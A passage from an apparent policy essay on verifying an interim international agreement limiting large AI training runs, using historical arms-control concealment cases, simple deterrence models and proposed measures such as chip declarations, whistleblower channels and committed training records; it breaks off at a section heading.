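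The outbreak had been visible, but its cause was still disputed 13 years later. In 1992, Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped where the victims had been and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. The investigators could have drawn that map in 1979 if the Soviet Union had let them in.

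#### Defectors and the admission of 1992

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 (in March according to Zilinskas, in October according to other accounts). According to FAS, he revealed an effort ten times larger than American and British intelligence had estimated. A second senior official, Kanatjan Alibekov (now Ken Alibek), defected in 1992.

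In May 1990 the American and British governments raised Pasechnik's information with Moscow privately rather than accusing it publicly, partly because they didn't want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader. Gorbachev said he knew nothing about such a programme, though officials had briefed him on it. Western experts visited some of the sites in 1991, and their hosts kept lying about what the visitors saw.

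The prospect of inspections under a different treaty, on chemical weapons, may have had more influence. By November 1986 the Politburo was setting dates for destroying its stockpiles of biological weapons and the machines used to fill them, because it expected that treaty to bring foreign inspectors into Soviet factories. The military delayed the work into 1990, and advanced research continued throughout. Getting rid of the most incriminating equipment reduced the danger but also destroyed evidence.

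In 1992 Yeltsin publicly admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the Biological Weapons Convention, and ordered the programme to end. That September Russia agreed with the United States and Britain on visits to suspect sites. Visits to civilian institutes continued until 1994. The three main military institutes never opened to visitors, because Russian negotiators insisted on settling definitions and procedures first and demanded access to American military laboratories abroad. Under Vladimir Putin, officials again claimed that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive.

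Zilinskas says the Soviet biological weapons programme broke international law for more than 20 years, though only 17 years passed between the Biological Weapons Convention's entry into force and Yeltsin's admission. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes that the programme's main history, a book of about 900 pages, still leaves open why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons and against whom it would have used them. The convention still has no verification system. The United States rejected a draft protocol to create one in 2001.

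### North Korea's frozen reactors and hidden centrifuges

Under the Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed on 21 October 1994, inspectors could watch only the plants that North Korea had agreed to freeze. The two main ways to make material for a nuclear bomb are to run a reactor and extract plutonium from the used fuel, or to enrich uranium, usually in thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges. A reactor gives off a lot of heat and is easy to see from orbit, but a centrifuge plant uses little power and can fit inside an ordinary industrial building.

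North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium programme, which consisted of a small working reactor and a plutonium extraction plant at Yongbyon, a fuel factory, and two larger reactors under construction. In return, an international consortium was to build it two modern reactors by a target date of 2003 and supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was ready. North Korea also agreed to take steps to implement a 1992 declaration with South Korea in which both had renounced uranium enrichment.

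For eight years, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used seals and cameras at Yongbyon to confirm that the reactor stood idle and that about 8,000 used fuel rods stayed in storage. The two larger reactors, which could have produced plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, decayed and never ran. But the agency had to wait until much of the first new reactor was complete to get full access to other sites. It also couldn't determine how much plutonium North Korea had extracted before 1994.

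American intelligence had to watch everything else. In 1998, it suspected that a huge underground site at Kumchang-ri was a secret reactor or plutonium plant. After long negotiations, American teams visited in 1999 and 2000 and found empty tunnels unsuitable for either. Meanwhile, North Korea was buying centrifuge technology from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer.

#### What the United States knew in 2002

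In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea had begun a centrifuge programme about two years earlier and had sought large quantities of materials for it in 2001. The agency also said North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more bombs a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. It published no location or picture of such a plant.

The month before, the American envoy James Kelly had confronted North Korean officials in Pyongyang. He reported that a senior official had admitted to the enrichment programme. North Korea later said the official had only asserted its right to have nuclear weapons. The two delegations spoke through interpreters, and neither government has published a full transcript.

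#### What came out later

Khan confessed in 2004 to supplying North Korea, and in 2006 Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, wrote that Khan had sent nearly two dozen centrifuges. In 2007 an American intelligence official said the agencies still had high confidence that North Korea had bought enrichment equipment, but only medium confidence that it had a programme able to produce uranium on a large scale.

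In November 2010 North Korea showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker a modern enrichment hall at Yongbyon, which his hosts said contained 2,000 centrifuges. Foreign monitors had been able to see the building until April 2009, so this was not the plant the CIA had described in 2002. But Hecker doubted that anyone could build such a hall in 18 months without years of practice somewhere else. The later evidence therefore confirms that North Korea was pursuing enrichment during the freeze, but not that a large plant was close to completion in 2002.

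#### Two accounts of the collapse

The Bush administration argued that North Korea had accepted oil and two reactors in exchange for giving up one route to the bomb while secretly pursuing another, and that continuing the deliveries would reward cheating.

North Korea said the United States had broken the agreement first. The new reactors were years behind schedule, and workers did not pour the first concrete until August 2002. Oil shipments had often arrived late. The United States had eased few sanctions and had not established normal relations. In January 2002, President George W. Bush called North Korea part of an "axis of evil".

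Both accounts rest on real events. The delays gave North Korea a reason to keep an alternative, but they don't excuse the enrichment programme, which probably began while oil was still arriving.

The consortium suspended oil deliveries in November 2002 over suspicions that North Korea was enriching uranium, a route to a bomb that nobody was inspecting. North Korea responded in December by removing the seals and cameras and expelling the inspectors, which ended all checks on plutonium production, the route inspectors understood well. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It then extracted plutonium from the stored rods and tested a bomb in October 2006.

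Large data centres are harder to hide than centrifuges, but an AI agreement that put inspectors only in declared ones would repeat the basic arrangement of 1994. Inspectors might truthfully report compliance at those sites for years, but their reports would not cover undeclared sites.

### The interim deal with Iran

On 24 November 2013 Iran reached an interim agreement, the Joint Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It took effect on 20 January 2014 for six months. The parties extended it repeatedly until they concluded a fuller agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, on 14 July 2015. The interim limits stayed in place until the new ones took effect in January 2016.

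Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5%. It agreed to dilute or convert its stock of uranium enriched to almost 20%, which was much closer to weapons grade. It also promised not to install more centrifuges at its plants in Natanz and Fordow, or start up an unfinished reactor at Arak that would have produced plutonium.

IAEA inspectors could visit Natanz and Fordow every day, and they could also see the workshops that made and assembled centrifuges. Workshop access was useful for detecting hidden plants, because a count of the parts made would show whether any were missing. But the interim deal didn't give inspectors a general right to go anywhere at short notice.

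The other governments kept their main oil and banking sanctions. They suspended some smaller ones and released $4.2 billion of Iran's frozen oil income in eight instalments during the first six months. Two instalments depended on the IAEA confirming that Iran had diluted agreed amounts of uranium. If Iran broke the deal, the payments would stop and the suspended sanctions could return. Iran could restart its centrifuges just as easily. Each side could take back most of what it had given up, so neither had to trust the other much. The Agreed Framework, in contrast, had depended on reactors that took many years to build.

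The main compliance dispute was small. In November 2014 the IAEA reported that Iran had fed uranium gas into a new type of centrifuge at a research plant. Critics called this a breach, and Iran argued that it was permitted research. Iran agreed to stop after the American government raised the matter. The parties could settle the dispute within weeks because inspectors had seen which machine was used and what had gone into it.

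Much of this was possible because the IAEA had already been monitoring Natanz for a decade. It knew how many centrifuges Iran had installed and how much uranium the country held. It also had cameras and seals in place, an agreed accounting method, and inspectors who knew the buildings. The extra work for the first six months cost only about €6 million. If the agency had needed to count everything for the first time, the initial term could have ended before anyone knew what the limits applied to.

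The agency's monthly reports showed that Iran was keeping its main commitments at the declared sites. The fuller agreement allowed wider inspections and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2018. Iran began openly exceeding its limits the following year.

In 2018 Israel publicly identified a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, and the IAEA later found traces of uranium there. The agency concluded in 2025 that Iran had kept undeclared nuclear material or contaminated equipment at the site from 2009 to 2018, which Iran disputes. Daily inspections at other sites had not revealed the material or equipment, which apparently remained from an older programme. Nobody has shown that Iran used it to break the interim limits.

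### How long the concealments lasted

| Hidden activity | Time before outsiders learned of it | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet preparations for the 1961 tests | About five months from the start of the logistics | The Soviet announcement |
| American hydronuclear experiments | 16 years | An official's memoirs |
| Soviet biological weapons programme | 14 years after the convention entered into force | A defector |
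| North Korean enrichment | Roughly two to five years | Purchases abroad and other intelligence |
| Iranian store at Turquzabad | About nine years | Israeli intelligence, then IAEA samples |

The times are approximate because some of the starting dates are estimates. Outsiders often suspected something earlier. The United States had doubts about Soviet biological research long before Pasechnik defected, but it didn't know the scale.

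People and purchases exposed more of the five cases than satellites did, and routine inspections exposed none. Three cases had no inspectors, and in North Korea and Iran the hidden activity took place away from the sites inspectors regularly visited. Only the Soviet test preparations were discovered within 18 months, and by then the Soviet Union no longer needed to keep them secret. An 18-month limit on training runs could therefore expire before an ordinary concealment was discovered. North Korea's purchases exposed it sooner than defectors or memoirs exposed the others, which is encouraging for efforts to catch violators through their chip purchases.

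The table can include only concealments that eventually failed. If, for illustration, each hidden activity had a 5% chance of exposure per year, about 36% would still be secret after 20 years. The known cases would then make concealment look shorter and less successful than it is. Activities that left little evidence, such as a few small experiments by a trusted team, are the most likely to be missing.

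The record can't show how common cheating is either, because nobody can be certain which governments kept an unchecked promise and which cheated without being caught.

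## Why a party complies or cheats, and what follows a suspected breach

Simple models show when cheating on an unchecked promise would pay. Suppose a party gains V from a breach that nobody discovers and loses L if the others catch it, and the chance of detection is p. If compliance counts as zero, the expected value of cheating is:

(1 − p) × V − p × L

A party gains on average by cheating when the chance of detection, p, is less than V ÷ (V + L), where V is its gain from an undetected breach and L is its loss if caught. If L is 4, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating is 20% when V is 1 and about 71% when V is 10.

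Weak monitoring can therefore deter cheating when the gain is small but fail when it is large. With L at 4, a 66% chance of detection would deter cheating for a gain of up to about 7.8, and a 47% chance for a gain of up to about 3.5. A government acts on its own estimates of these numbers, so one that overrates its secrecy may cheat even when detection is likely.

The formula assumes that a violator loses its gain when the others catch it, but copies of the trained model may survive. If the violator keeps V either way, it gains from cheating when p is less than V ÷ L. With V at 10 and L at 4, even certain detection would not deter it.

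### How belief in a decisive lead raises the temptation

A Lawfare article that considers the AI race misguided says many people in it think the winner will "rule the world". It adds that coming second could mean annihilation in a war against an opponent with unassailable, AI-powered military dominance. A government that believes this gives V a very high value, because a secret run might let it win the race and avoid the danger of coming second.

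V also depends on what the other parties have. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, give the example of a state already skilled in nuclear technology. Monitors can watch it less closely if it is allowed a hundred nuclear weapons than if it is allowed none, because a few secret weapons would then change the balance of power much less. Similarly, a secret AI model would matter less if everyone already had models almost as good.

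A party that expects to win openly may have no reason to accept a limit. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a milder agreement, under which the United States and China would tell each other about large training runs in advance. He thinks both might want such warnings if neither expected a small lead to last. If a large lead could become permanent, the country behind would welcome the warnings and the leader would have little reason to give them.

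### Restraint over time

A party that cheats may also lose the benefits of future restraint. Let b be what it gains from mutual restraint in each period, say a month, and let δ be the weight it gives to the next month compared with this one. If δ is 0.9, a benefit next month counts for 90% of the same benefit now, and a benefit the month after for 81%. If one breach ends the agreement for good, a party complies as long as its one-time gain from cheating is at most:

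δb ÷ (1 − δ)

When b is 1, complying remains worthwhile as long as the gain from cheating is no more than 9 if δ is 0.9, or no more than 1 if δ is 0.5. A government that expects superintelligence within months, or fears losing power soon, may give the future as little weight as in the second case.

A fixed end date weakens restraint in this model. In the last month of an 18-month agreement, the parties have no future benefits to lose, so cheating is worthwhile if it brings any gain. Both can foresee this, so neither expects restraint in month 18, and they therefore have nothing to lose by cheating in month 17 either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier month, back to the first.

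Real governments rarely plan so strictly, but they would have less to lose as the end approached, even if they expected everyone to comply until then. With the same numbers, the future benefits are worth about 7.5 in the first month, 4.2 with six months still to come, and 0.9 with one month still to come.

The prospect of renewal can restore much of the incentive to comply. Suppose the parties see an 80% chance that a permanent agreement will follow, unless someone discovers a breach first. Even in the final month of the interim limits, a violator would risk losing expected future benefits of 0.8 × 9, or 7.2. This may help explain why the United States and the Soviet Union kept to their 1972 missile freeze after it expired, while they were negotiating its replacement.

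An end date probably matters less for training runs than it does in the model. A secret run is most valuable while the others are holding back, so a violator that starts in the last month gains only a short head start. As the end date approaches, the temptation to cheat therefore shrinks along with the penalty.

Coe and Vaynman use a more detailed model with no end date, in which one state might arm secretly while another watches. Each period of secret work has a chance λ of success, which the other side then notices. If the work hasn't succeeded yet, monitoring reveals it with probability τ. The work costs k per period. G is how much better off the violator would be with the new weapon than if the other side caught and punished it, and S is what the two states together save by having a deal. The deal can hold if:

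δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the most that the other state can threaten to withdraw, weighted by the chance of discovery, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. With invented values of δ = 0.9, τ = 0.3, S = 5 and k = 0.1, the deal can withstand a G of about 20 if secret work has a 10% chance of success each period, but only about 7 if the chance is 50%. A violator that already has a data centre may need only a month for a secret training run, which leaves far less time for detection than the years it took to build a battleship.

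### Restraint between governments that distrust each other

None of these conditions requires the parties to trust each other's intentions. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University makes a similar point about the proposed US–China alert system for AI incidents. He thinks the two governments need only acknowledge that they share vulnerabilities (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). But George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, expects them to agree on substance only after they have built mutual trust.

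Recent relations between the US and China support Chen's caution. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation, which China called groundless. A government that found a suspicious data centre would also need to reach officials on the other side. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake.

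Informal restraint can last for a while under such conditions. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), from the American defence research organisation CNA, notes that the nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61 held for nearly three years under two US presidents. It attributes the difficulties in the talks on a permanent ban to uncertainty about verification, domestic pressure to resume testing and competition for world opinion.

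Pressure in the United States to end the nuclear test moratorium grew without proof of a Soviet violation. According to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, which covers its records for 1961–63, the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the moratorium was delaying weapons development and endangering national security. A panel of experts advised resuming tests if the Geneva talks didn't progress in time. An unverified limit on AI training would probably face similar pressure from companies and military planners, who could cite a risk of cheating that nobody could rule out.

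### Access that reassures also exposes secrets

Coe and Vaynman attribute the rarity of arms control to what inspections reveal besides compliance. A visit that confirms a base has no banned weapons may also show how to attack it. In their model, if monitoring had no such military side effects, two states could always agree on enough of it to support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. At worst, the other side would see the cheating at once and respond just as it would have without a deal.

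Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office. That office had been in charge of hiding the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to examine it. But it also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

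The 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows that careful design can limit what inspections reveal. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The final arrangement allowed intrusive inspections but gave access to only one production plant, where a sensor showed whether each missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

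Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, applies this argument to training limits. The same cluster may serve customers, researchers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. To check a run's size, monitors might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The answers could also reveal how quickly the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading company trains its models.

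A monitor with more capable AI can get more evidence of compliance from the same data, but it can also work out more secrets, including from records it stored years earlier. The inspected state may therefore restrict its data, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic critics can then use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Daley wants monitoring systems to separate the finding on compliance from all other information, and to let the inspected party check what information leaves the site. He says no one has yet shown that this works against a hostile state.

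Coe and Vaynman suggest giving access to a third party that would report only whether a state was complying. Both governments would have to trust it to be impartial and to keep their secrets.

### Three inspections or seven

The talks on a complete nuclear test ban show how hard it is to agree on how much access is enough. The United States wanted to inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors because a small underground test could be mistaken for an earthquake. In August 1960 it suggested 20 inspections and the Soviet Union offered three, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying that the West wanted inspections only to send in spies.

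In a letter to Kennedy on 19 December 1962, Khrushchev agreed to a few inspections a year. He believed the chief American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered to accept two to four, but Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten. According to the US State Department, the conversations had been informal, with no interpreter. By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven inspections, and the Soviet Union would accept two or three.

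Daley argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not results from seismology. A rough calculation supports him. Suppose instruments recorded 70 ambiguous tremors a year and one was a secret test. Seven random inspections would have a 10% chance of finding it, and three would have a 4% chance. If analysts could narrow the list to ten tremors, the chances would be 70% and 30%. With L at 4, as before, a 70% chance of detection would deter cheating for a gain of up to about 9, and a 30% chance would deter it for a gain of up to about 1.7. Science could improve the estimates, but someone still had to decide how tempting a secret test was and how much risk to accept.

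Observers drew different conclusions from these numbers. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* (March 1963) took the request for only seven inspections as a tacit admission that a treaty needed very few. Opponents of a ban could point out that a country might muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how practical it would be or what other traces it would leave.

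In July Khrushchev refused all inspections, which ended hopes of a complete ban. Negotiators of a training limit would similarly have to decide how small a secret run monitors must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability. Daley expects some objections to expose real flaws and others to be technical demands meant to kill the agreement.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose monitors screen 1,000 industrial sites, two of which contain covert data centres. The screen catches 90% of covert sites and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

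- real sites flagged: 2 × 0.9 = 1.8
- innocent sites flagged: 998 × 0.05 = 49.9

The first test would flag about 52 sites, of which about two would be covert, so a flagged site has only about a 3.5% chance of being covert. A second test of the same quality, with independent errors, would leave about four flagged sites, each still with only about a 39% chance of being covert.

O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, explains why governments can reasonably disagree about the same alarm. The screen flags 90% of covert sites and 5% of innocent ones, so by Bayes' rule an alarm multiplies the odds that a site is covert by 18. An official who gave the site a 0.2% chance of being covert before the alarm should now give it 3.5%, while one who gave it 10% should now give it 67%.

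Under the same rule, a refusal of inspections may be only weak evidence of guilt. If a guilty state would refuse 95% of the time and an innocent state with secrets to protect would refuse 80% of the time, a refusal raises the odds of guilt by only about a fifth. American officials treated Iraq's obstruction as much stronger evidence than that.

O'Neill also shows that a better verification system can leave a government less certain after an alarm. If the other side had a 30% chance of cheating under the old system, an alarm of strength 18 would make guilt 89% likely. Suppose a better system has an alarm strength of 45, and the other side knows this, so its chance of cheating falls to 2%. An alarm would then make guilt only 48% likely. The evidence is more ambiguous because the better system has deterred most violations, so critics who judge verification by how certain they are after an alarm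 would prefer the worse system.

False accusations also weaken the reason to comply. Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, studied short-notice inspections of suspect sites for the Livermore weapons laboratory. They give undetected cheating a value of 1 and a false accusation a value of 0. Peaceful compliance (C) and punished cheating (D) are in between. If x is the chance of a response to cheating and y the chance that an honest party is left alone, compliance pays when:

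x(1 − D) + yC > 1

If C is 0.7 and D is 0.2, a monitor that responds to 90% of violations and accuses 5% of honest parties gives a total of about 1.39, so a party does better by complying. An overeager monitor that responds to 98% of violations but accuses 80% of honest parties gives about 0.92, and an overcautious one that responds to only 30% of violations and almost never accuses honest parties gives about 0.93, so in both cases a party does better by cheating.

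### What follows detection

In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that a violator that expects to be caught may still cheat unless it fears consequences worse than its gains. His article "After Detection—What?" followed in January 1961. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recounts Iklé's doubts about most of the available penalties. Iklé thought people around the world would forget violations too quickly for world opinion to be an effective penalty. He expected sanctions to affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones and to be hard to sustain.

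Iklé also doubted that an injured country could deter cheating by merely restoring the military balance. The violator would gain if nobody noticed and be no worse off if somebody did, which he summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the first model, L is then about zero, so cheating is worthwhile at any chance of detection below 100%. He wanted the injured country to be ready to go further by spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race.

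Deterrence is weaker still if governments don't always respond. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington avoids acting on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. If a government responds to only half the breaches it detects, and the violator otherwise keeps its gain, the chance of detection needed to deter a breach rises from 20% to 40% when L is 4 and V is 1. If V is 10 and L is still 4, even certain detection would not deter a breach.

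A sensible response also depends on how sure the government is that the other party is guilty. By O'Neill's reasoning, it should act when the expected benefit of acting against a guilty party exceeds the expected harm of acting against an innocent one. If acting against an innocent party does a fiftieth as much harm as missing a real breach, acting is worthwhile when the chance of guilt is above about 2%. If it does 20 times as much harm, the chance has to be above about 95%.

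Consultation is therefore the obvious response to a first alarm. A mistaken question does little harm, especially in a private forum like the SALT commission, and an honest party can explain itself. But a violator can prolong the talks until its run is finished. If the run takes a month and each exchange of questions takes two weeks, two exchanges give it enough time.

**Suspension** means the injured party stops keeping some or all of its own promises. It can do this quickly and without allies, so the threat is credible. But the injured party would resume training months behind the violator, and suspending everything would end the restraint it wanted. Daley proposes smaller steps that the parties would agree on in advance, such as tighter inspections or the loss of access to each other's markets.

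**Sanctions** can hurt a violator more than suspension does, but usually only if other countries join in. Roberts notes that countries with little to fear from a breach have little interest in punishing it. Other governments may also doubt the evidence. The Reagan administration failed to persuade many allies that the Soviet Union and its partners had used chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and South-East Asia, and this damaged American credibility for years. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to bring North Korea to the 1994 agreement, but the 2002 oil cut-off had the opposite effect. Withholding chips would be a natural sanction for breaching AI limits, but it would take effect slowly against a state that already had enough for its run.

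#### The case for force and the objections to it

MIRI's draft treaty allows the most forceful response. It begins with diplomacy and sanctions but lets members disrupt a prohibited project and, if necessary, destroy its data centres. MIRI's researchers expect leaders to accept this if they come to believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Leaders who believed that would see a limited strike as less dangerous than a finished model. An attack could also stop a training run before it finished, whereas sanctions might only punish the party responsible afterwards.

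The belief that superintelligence would kill everyone would justify using force to stop a secret training run, but a leader who held that belief would have no reason to start one. The threat of force therefore matters mainly against a government that doesn't share the fear, and that government would regard an attack on its data centres as aggression. If it had nuclear weapons, it might not believe the threat, or might retaliate if attacked.

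False alarms are a more serious problem for military force than for any other response. A 3.5% chance that a site is covert, or even a 39% chance, doesn't justify bombing it, and the Iraq war shows that governments can go to war over weapons that don't exist. A strike would also come too late if the violator had already copied the model elsewhere.

Severe enforcement also makes the transparency problem worse. A state that declares its data centres gives the others a list of targets. If it thinks they might bomb those sites by mistake or on a pretext, it has more reason to hide some. Force may be appropriate as a last resort against a confirmed project, but an interim agreement without inspectors would rarely produce evidence strong enough to justify it.

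### Whether an unchecked limit is better than none

Critics of an unverified limit argue that it would let whoever cheats take the lead. The essay *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) calls for technical checks so that neither country has to trust the other naively. Kennedy drew a similar lesson from the nuclear test moratorium.

A cheater's potential gain depends on who is ahead and how fast a secret project can go. Suppose one country leads by 12 months and pauses for 18 months. If its rival cheats and progresses at full speed, the rival ends up six months ahead. At half speed, it makes nine months' progress and is still three months behind. A hidden project would probably be slower than an open one because it would have fewer chips, fewer staff and, while the leader paused, fewer new models to copy.

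A country that is behind has no lead to protect it if the other side cheats. If China complied and the United States cheated, the gap between them would immediately start to grow. China therefore has good reason to want checks on the United States, but Coe and Vaynman would expect a closed state to lose more secrets than an open one by accepting checks on itself.

Supporters of an early limit think restraint could benefit each side regardless of what the other does. The Center for American Progress argues that efforts to keep AI under control need time more than anything else, and that the United States and China could create more of it. *America First* goes further and considers whether the United States could slow down alone, since in its view no other country can produce a frontier model. It also questions the assumption that China would overtake the United States.

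These writers think V in the first model may be small or even negative. Suppose a secret lead is worth 10 to the violator, but the run has a 10% chance of causing a disaster worth −200 to the violator. The expected value of cheating is then 10 − 20, or −10, even if nobody ever finds out. If the chance of disaster is only 2%, the expected value is +6 and cheating is tempting again. The two sides therefore disagree more about how dangerous the next models are to the people who build them than about satellites and inspectors.

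A government can't see how dangerous its rival thinks large AI models are, and neither Washington nor Beijing has acted as if it thought the danger outweighed the value of a lead. An unverified limit between them would be a gamble, though a more reasonable one if the limit were brief and the leading country were clearly ahead.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes checking a limit without a long wait for new technology, by putting inspectors in laboratories and data centres to question staff and examine equipment by hand. It claims that this would make unapproved runs extremely hard to hide, which is plausible at sites the inspectors know about. But the inspectors would see many of the secrets that Daley expects governments to protect, so each government would have to decide before inspections began how much exposure it could accept.

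## Terms an interim agreement could carry from the first day

A full inspection system would take years to build and would expose many secrets, but the parties could adopt several weaker measures as soon as an agreement took effect. Most of these would require more legal, clerical and diplomatic work than engineering.

### Declarations and a ban on concealment

The parties could begin by exchanging lists of their AI chips and the buildings that house them. A data centre left off the lists would then be a breach whatever its chips were doing. An accuser would only have to show that the chips existed, which is far easier than showing what they had computed. For large sites the list is easy to compile, because the owners know what they have. The main drawback is that a complete list shows where armed forces and intelligence agencies keep their computing.

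A party that means to cheat will leave a site out of its reports, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats self-reporting as a supplement to verification.

A ban on concealment would burden the parties even less and would reveal little that satellites can't already photograph. It would make camouflage itself a breach, though it wouldn't reveal training inside a declared building. General wording in the 1972 missile freeze caused years of argument, so the parties would do better to name specific acts, such as covering cooling equipment or burying a power line without notice.

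In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues repeat the old promise not to interfere with national technical means, but they define the term to include cyber capabilities. A company that kept a foreign spy out of its network could then be accused of obstructing verification. The draft protects only methods that comply with international law, but governments disagree about which cyber operations do. An interim agreement could avoid the problem by protecting only satellites and other remote sensors.

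### A body for disputes and protection for staff

A standing body for disputes needs only a small staff and a secure line. It would limit how long a violator could stall, though it wouldn't block any route to a breach. In the MIRI draft, a party that receives a question must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation. Five days is a long time if the threshold is low, since 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. If the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, that is less than 2% of the violator's run. The other side can also learn something from each question about what the questioner can see.

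Protected reporting channels for staff cover more routes to a covert breach than any other early measure, because employees may know about hidden buildings, mislabelled jobs and rented foreign chips. The MIRI draft voids confidentiality agreements that would stop someone from reporting a breach. It also protects the relatives of people who report, and it commits the parties to offer asylum and safe travel. The asylum offer has precedents. A 1949 American law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists. The draft does not offer to pay informants, which might look like paying citizens to betray their country.

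Employees who reported in bad faith or by mistake could expose companies' trade secrets. The larger weakness is that whistleblowers would have to rely on a promise of protection from the same government that was planning the breach. The draft also makes mistreating a whistleblower a violation, but outsiders might never hear of the mistreatment.

### New chips, fewer sites and idle machines

Tracking new chips would make it harder to add to a hidden stock. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an early version of the draft, Scher (2025) estimated that about three factories make all the logic dies, the main processors inside AI chips. Inspectors could record the dies leaving those factories and follow them to declared data centres. They would learn each factory's output and customers, information that manufacturers regard as sensitive.

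Most of these factories belong to TSMC in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants through an arrangement with the United States, although Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China has an emerging supply chain of its own, so inspectors would also need access there. The draft would halt production at any plant that inspectors couldn't track.

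Tracking new chips does not cover those already sold. If the world's stock keeps doubling about every nine months, as recent sales suggest, three-quarters of all chips would be new and tracked after 18 months. But Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips can train the same model whether the world has 20 million chips or 80 million.

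Moving chips into fewer sites makes scattered training harder, because any sizeable group of chips found elsewhere is suspicious. Under the MIRI draft, large data centres stay where they are and keep their owners. Owners of small clusters move them into monitored buildings and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. The moves could take months because the receiving sites may need more space and power. Chips could also disappear on the way, so the draft calls for 14 days' notice of every transfer and a chance for inspectors to watch. The consolidated chips would still be ready for an open breakout, but they would be easier to seize or disable.

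Switching chips off is the easiest measure to check, since the other side wouldn't need to see any code, but it is also the most expensive. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the owner of 100,000 idle H100s would lose about $144 million in rent every 30 days. The parties could limit the cost by idling only their newest clusters, or equal amounts of capacity on each side. The owner could still switch the chips back on within days.

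### Records for inspectors who come later

An agreement could also require the parties to preserve evidence now for inspectors to examine later. The idea goes back to Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposed that software built into AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in memory, in a form an inspector could later retrieve. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it produced those weights. Tracking chip sales would stop anyone from gathering a large number of chips outside the system.

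In an interim agreement, owners could keep the records themselves without waiting for new chip software:

1. The owner logs every large job, including which chips it used and when, and saves the code, the data and regular snapshots of the model.
2. The owner computes a cryptographic commitment for each file and gives it to the other party the same day. The string would expose any later change without revealing the file.
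3. When inspectors arrive, perhaps years later, they check the files against the strings and compare the logged work with what the chips could have done.
4. They re-run random segments between snapshots on trusted chips.

Later work has mainly added detail to the last two steps. Scher compares re-running to checking a cryptocurrency transaction, because confirming a small piece of work takes far less computing than doing all of it. Harack and colleagues propose a jointly guarded data centre where inspectors could examine the files.

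Storing model snapshots would be cheap. Hourly snapshots of a model with 100 billion weights, at 200 gigabytes each, would total about 2,600 terabytes over 18 months and cost about $53,000 to store at an assumed $20 per terabyte. Protecting the archive would cost more, because it would hold a copy of every model a thief might want. Inference records would also raise privacy concerns, because they could contain customers' private conversations.

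#### What the records could catch

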